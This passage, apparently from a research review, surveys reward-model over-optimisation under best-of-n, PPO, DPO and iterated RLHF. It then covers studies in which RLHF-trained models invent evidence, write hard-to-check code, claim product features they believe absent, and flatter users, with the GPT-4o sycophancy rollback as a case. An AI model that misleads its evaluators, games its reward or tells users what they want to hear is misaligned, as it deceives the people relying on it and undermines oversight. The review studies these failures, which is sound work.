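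The fall came late and mattered little in practice, since 100 solutions already gave most of the benefit. Whether accuracy falls at all depends on the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n by comparing the top scores of correct and incorrect answers. Depending on the two score distributions, accuracy can keep improving or rise and then fall. If the scores are normally distributed, a large spread in the scores of incorrect answers can cause the fall.

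Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. Among answers that score above 1, right ones outnumber wrong ones by two to one. Above 3, they are equally common. Above 6, there are about 110 wrong answers for every right one, even though right answers have the higher average score overall. Wrong answers are more common at very high scores because the scoring error varies more for them than for right answers.

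*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that once one more sample has stopped helping, a much larger number will not help either, provided that true quality first rises with the proxy's ranking of the answers and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single turning point makes the best setting much easier to find. However, the guarantee can fail for a mixture of questions because, as *Whether or Where?* points out, easy questions may peak early and hard ones late, which can give the combined curve several turning points. A set of scientific questions of mixed difficulty could easily behave like this, and a single value of n would then be too high for some of them and too low for others.

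### Why a safe distance for one method is not safe for another

Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the peak and to pass it. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to move as far as the summarisation policy at 250 nats.

Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting model already gives, so its KL distance from that model grows with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the policy in small steps, each building on the last, and without a penalty its distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this movement may have nothing to do with reward. A policy that switched from American to British spelling would move many nats without getting better or worse. A small change in the right place can affect reward far more, as in the heavy-tailed example, where 0.0003 nats were enough to raise the average reward by 10. A budget of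 20 nats may be too large for best-of-n even if it is conservative for PPO.

The proxy reward is a better common scale for comparing PPO with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated summaries from the two methods similarly when their average proxy rewards were equal, even though the PPO policy had moved further.

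Increasing the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. In experiments that varied the penalty's weight, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a larger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance. At any given distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty is still a convenient way to limit how far the policy moves, but developers have to determine the right distance separately.

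### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for the ideal policy can be rearranged to give the rewards that any policy implies. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the raters' choices.

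Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat the reference summaries. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. When β was small enough to constrain the policy only weakly, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO led to the least over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest model.

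The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but it doesn't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, one in which a rater preferred the first answer to the second and one in which another rater preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the policy makes these two answers relative to each other. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to the third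 answer and splits the rest evenly between the first two. Real data cover a tiny part of the possible answers, so there are many such gaps. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the training data.

A developer would have trouble noticing this from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied rewards on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

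### Do larger policies over-optimise more?

Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a larger policy over-optimises a reward model sooner. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. They compared only two sizes, and they describe this part of their work as brief.

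Later results are mixed on whether larger models over-optimise less. In the DPO experiments, the smallest model did worst. At the same settings, it moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a survey of how such problems change with scale, cites this result alongside earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, getting a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

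*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its reward models were language models that wrote verdicts, some after reasoning first. With reward models that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout. When the reward models reasoned first, the largest policy reached the highest quality but also declined first, after peaking around training step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded training. A learned model, rather than people, again measured the policies' quality.

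This may be consistent with the 2022 result, because one study counts training steps and the other measures KL distance. A large policy could reach its peak in fewer steps but at the same KL distance. The number of steps still matters to developers, because a schedule that suits a small policy may run far past the peak of a large one.

### Fresh comparisons between rounds

Developers often repeat RLHF: they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimise again. The 2022 formula gives a prediction for this. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

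R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the gain from a single round. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short, but they did not test this.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds with fresh comparisons, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold reward even at large distances. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation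 remained in every variant.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, probably in part because it used more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did far better than those of the first round, so labels for the kind of answers the policy now gives must help too. Averaging the reward models from different rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one.

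The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the worst choice in the experiments. A policy that had over-optimised in the early rounds did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option, although it discards anything the policy learned in earlier rounds. New comparisons can repair a reward model more easily than they can repair a policy that has already exploited it.

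### The gold reward is also a judge

The gold reward in the 2022 study was itself a model of people's preferences. The curves therefore measure how far a policy can be optimised before the proxy reward diverges from the gold reward, but they cannot reveal errors in the gold reward itself. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because labels can also differ from what people want and their design excludes that source of over-optimisation. They mention a simulated robot hand, trained from human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. The same limitation applies to the later studies that use a gold reward model, and to the win rates from GPT-4.

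The proxies may also be more similar to the gold model than a reward model is to its judge in real training. They had the same architecture as the gold model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both favour a confident tone, a policy that sounds increasingly confident raises both rewards.

Correctness could peak before or after the gold reward does. It might peak later if the gold reward fell only because the answers had become tediously long while remaining true. It will tend to peak earlier if the gold model overrates persuasive errors. As an illustration, suppose the gold reward under best-of-n follows the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, while correctness follows the same formula with β = 0.3. Correctness then peaks at about 43 samples and the gold reward at 1,400, by which point correctness has lost a quarter of its peak gain.

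## Does training on human approval make models more convincing than correct?

Researchers need human judges and questions with known answers, rather than a reward model, to test whether optimisation makes wrong answers more persuasive to people. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF, asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, and compared those judgements with the known answers. People approved more of the answers after training, but hardly any more were correct. Critics have since found serious faults in the reading-comprehension half of the experiment.

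### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the right answer. A Llama 2 model had to pick an option and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A DeepSeek-Coder model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

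Wen and colleagues first trained both models to imitate good examples, then trained them with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models separately. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this because people in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

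People then judged both models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. All the judges had passed a training round, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

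### Where the extra approval came from

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups.

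If correctness had not changed, the rise in approved wrong answers would equal half the sum of the changes in approval and evaluator error, because each extra approval of a wrong answer adds an error and each extra approval of a right answer removes one. On that assumption, approved wrong answers rose by about 14.3 points in programming, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. With the general reward model, they account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8. Evaluators in that setup ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

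Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few easily misled people could not have produced the overall increase. Evaluators also tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

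### Better arguments for wrong answers

Before RLHF, the reading model often invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and in some arguments the model switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the model defended the same option throughout an argument. It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who checked. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

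The programs changed in a similar way. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though those tests had played no part in training, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. The original model had used a helper function, which made its mistake easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on testing. These programs also had fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

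Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than before. On the reading task, the reward ignored argument quality. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Since the training was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the extra persuasiveness came from the imperfect rewards.

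They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly spotted flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on the RLHF model the probe did little better than guessing.

None of the questions were scientific, and both models were small and are now old. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers, but it might also argue more convincingly for those it did give. The time limits were strict, though Wen and colleagues point out that anonymous raters may spend only about a minute on a comparison. The programming reward was based on a simulation of how people test code and included no human preferences.

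### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found a more basic problem. The reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. They scored each answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The policy received only the opening of the passage, cut at about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a policy can rarely learn to answer correctly, although it can still learn to make its answers convincing.

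They reran the training with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made a very large difference. But even with cut passages, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the fall in the original run must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

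Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because real judges often cannot check a long source either. An appendix to the Wen paper lists the reward model's inputs without a passage, but the main text does not mention the omission. The defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the policy, since a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the policy read the text.

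The reading result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF fails to improve correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is still unknown whether RLHF makes the remaining mistakes more convincing. Suppose that in the repaired version the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that readers accept would fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers, even though readers would catch a smaller proportion of the model's mistakes.

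The programming experiment has milder faults. A limit of 384 tokens cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the same limit on the output may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, so its results stand, with the caveat that these limits may have affected them. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that these experiments show how strongly it affects models in standard RLHF.

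### When the model has the facts and the rater does not

A shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the uninformed policy. A buyer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The assistant has a table that lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or leaves it out. Liang and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 1,200 scenarios of each kind, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

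| What the assistant's table contained | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims were about products whose table listed the feature. Afterwards the figure was 39%, hardly better than the 33% it would have reached by always claiming the feature. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The estimated beliefs had changed much less than the claims, which suggests that the model still had the information but had stopped reporting it.

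*RLHS* (2025), which introduced these shopping scenarios, tracked satisfaction ratings and real usefulness to the buyer during training. Ratings rose steadily while usefulness fell sharply. When the feedback instead accounted for the purchase's simulated outcome, usefulness rose. The models are small and the task is artificial, but the mechanism does not depend on cut passages, because it needs only a rater who cannot check a claim when rating it.

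### Agreement with the user's beliefs

A model can also win approval by agreeing with users when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Those models are now several generations old. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. That is a milder challenge and a different measure, so the two results do not show how much models have improved.

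To see whether human preferences were a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better fitted the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the raters chose. Fitting the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

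The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also favoured the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's exchange with a model, so a liking for flattery cannot easily explain their mistakes. Either they shared the misconception or the answer persuaded them. The test was demanding because each persuasive answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples from a model instructed to be sycophantic.

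Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But over the course of reinforcement learning, Claude 2 more often repeated users' mistakes and flattered work they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier training stages must have contributed.

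Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took questions that included a user's mistaken belief and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew, while on the rest it produced less. The same reward model can therefore raise or lower a model's average sycophancy, depending on the mix of questions.

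The latest evidence suggests that human raters favour agreeable answers less strongly than the early work implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three human preference datasets, separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid or doubtful ones. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena.

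Raters' preference for agreement did not disappear when agreement was less appropriate. For contested factual claims, it was 9.8 points in Anthropic's data and 7.8 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on who the raters are, what they see and what they are instructed to do. They also warn that raters who rightly reward agreement with valid claims may still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

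Strong optimisation can amplify even a weak preference. When two answers in Anthropic's data differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, this would imply a reward gap of about 0.35, and the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35. A real reward model that also rewards truth would reduce this effect on questions where it can distinguish true answers from false ones.

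Replacing the raters with a judge model does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubric rewards that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose rubrics played down the same values. The team had picked values likely to increase sycophancy, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

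### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become far too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

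The second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

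Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, although none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would be expected to do well in it.

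This is the clearest case here of approval-based training going wrong in a widely used product, but evidence about its cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the ratings. The ratings also came from users reacting to answers about their own lives. Paid annotators judging other people's questions have less reason to reward flattery, and Chandna and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of feedback as equivalent.

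After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. That should help more with flattery, which testers can notice in conversation, than with subtle scientific errors.

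## Which signs of quality do reward models mistake for correctness?

A developer can check a reward model for misplaced preferences before training any policy on it. The usual audit compares the rewards for two answers that differ in one feature, such as length. If the content is the same and the longer version consistently gets the higher reward, the model is rewarding length itself. If long wrong answers outscore short right ones, length outweighs correctness. A correlation between reward and length across ordinary answers would not show that the model rewards length itself, because longer answers often contain more information.

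### Altering one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting would affect both. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored 100 such pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

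The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of the human judges preferred it in only 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. Each human figure is based on about 90 pairs, after excluding ties and split votes, and could be off by up to ten points, but both gaps are much larger than that. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

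Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a reward model disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs, since average rates can hide such disagreement. For jargon and vagueness, the model disagreed in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, and the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs to look for the source of the biases. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, which on its own would justify a reward gap of only 0.18. People in the audit mostly rejected jargon, even though preferred answers in the training data were slightly more likely to contain it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in ordinary data occur together with other things that the audit holds fixed. Answers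 full of technical terms often have more technical content too, so rewarding the terms alone would be a case of causal Goodhart.

### Length and formatting

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures indicating that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Some of this preference is probably deserved, since a fuller explanation can be better. But a reward model that learns this preference too strongly will give a higher score to a chemistry answer that restates the question, defines familiar terms and adds headings such as "Mechanism" and "Key evidence" to two-sentence sections. Such additions matter for correctness if they can raise the score enough to outweigh an error.

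Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test this. It has 1,327 prompts covering general knowledge, maths, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Both answers usually come from GPT-4o, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, in three groups:

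- On the easy split, the right answer has the richer style.
- On the normal split, both answers have the same style.
- On the hard split, the wrong answer has the richer style.

Guessing would score 50% on each split. A hard score below 50% means that a richer style usually beats correctness.

In one example, an open reward model gave a reward of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong version then raised the reward to 4.66.

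In 2024, the reward model with the best overall score got 46.6% on the hard split, and only 28.4% on its maths questions. The best models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reach about 90%. They were trained on 26 million curated pairs, some labelled by people who had to use a search engine to check factual claims.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
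| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested in 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with 14 million more pairs whose labels were reversed | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on 75,000 older pairs (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

These top scores are not typical. The Qwen3 model was trained on the same 26 million pairs as the first Llama model but scored 16 points lower on the hard split. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning when it is uncertain. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a reward model on an older public dataset with the standard method and got a result much like those of 2024. Its 42.4% average also overstates how well it judges correctness, because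 it almost always recognises when to refuse a harmful request. Its hard scores were 29.9% for general knowledge, 29.1% for code and 21.4% for maths, so it scored a more polished wrong solution to a maths problem above the right one nearly four times out of five.

A high score on the hard split can also be misleading. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on the hard split and 0% on the easy one. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, shows a mild version of this: it scores higher on the hard split than on the easy one. Methods for removing style bias often have the same effect, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found it in several existing methods.

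Some recent reward models seem to have overcorrected for the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 180 words, a correct one of similar length, and a wordy correct one of almost 480 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the concise correct solution over the wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, but chose the wordy correct one over the wrong one 83.7% of the time. The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was wordy. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 86.5% on the hard split of RM-Bench, fell from 75.2% to 67.7%.

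An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the wordy solutions and may have added some mistakes. But when Fein and colleagues removed the length signal from inside the Allen Institute's model, its score on those solutions rose to 75.5%, so length accounts for most of the drop. Training a policy on such a reward model would encourage it to leave steps out of a derivation, which makes errors harder for a reader to find.

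### Jargon and vagueness

In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the plain answer is that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the version with jargon is that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". An expert would find the second version no more informative, and a layperson could not tell whether its terms are used correctly. Scientists need technical terms, so a policy could use a good deal more of them before anybody objected.

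Vagueness is hard for raters to spot. Asked why ice floats, a model could answer that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice, which makes ice about 8% less dense than water. It could also answer that molecular, structural and thermodynamic factors all contribute. A rater might find a mistake in the first answer, but the second contains almost nothing to check. If raters mainly punish the errors they find, vague answers will be rated well in the preference data.

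Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on research questions, because these call for specific answers. They used 78 human-written questions about natural language processing and generated 22 similar ones. Three of the researchers judged the answers, since the questions needed specialist knowledge. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. One question asked how the field had studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer described the move to neural models and how researchers fine-tune them on ambiguous dialogues, while the vague one had headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under each. Most of the human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

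This part of the audit is closest to scientific reasoning, but the judges knew what the experiment was about, and they judged which answer was better without separately checking whether its claims were true. The vague answer in the example was also formatted as a list, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be due to that structure.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how a confident tone affects the people who provide the labels. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the texts' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for comparison.

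Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though good texts may come across as more assertive. Ratings of complexity and quality had a correlation of 0.53, but raters had some reason to link the two, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts. None of the tasks were scientific, and the researchers knew the hypothesis when they checked the texts. Still, the result explains how preference data could come to favour confident answers even when every rater is trying to reward accuracy.

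Confident wording is an unreliable cue to correctness because models can sound confident without good grounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.064 between the assertiveness of a model's text and the model's internal certainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by adding a confidence score to the end of each answer. They compared two versions of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and one with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. When Leng and colleagues trained policies with ordinary PPO, the models generally became more accurate, but their stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This is better evidence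 than an audit of reward models alone, because the change in the policy is consistent with the bias in the reward model.

The bias persists in recent reward models. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and compared them with plain wrong ones. On average, the five models scored the correct answer above the wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often with the hedge than without it. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time. The same model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in only 2.4% of cases, although a hedge is appropriate when the answer is wrong. The Allen Institute's model did better on one of the four datasets, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher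 62.6% of the time.

The experiment tested only one sentence, an empty disclaimer that a user may reasonably dislike. It does not show how reward models treat specific caveats, such as an error margin or a remark that two trials disagree. Correct scientific answers often include such caveats. If reward models penalise them too, a policy could raise its reward by presenting a disputed finding as settled.

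### Agreement and a familiar style

Recent reward models still favour sycophantic answers. Fein and colleagues took questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate and the old DeBERTa model the highest, with the Allen Institute's model at 58%. So if a student asks for help with a derivation and mentions the wrong expected result, a derivation that reaches that result could get a higher reward than a correct one.

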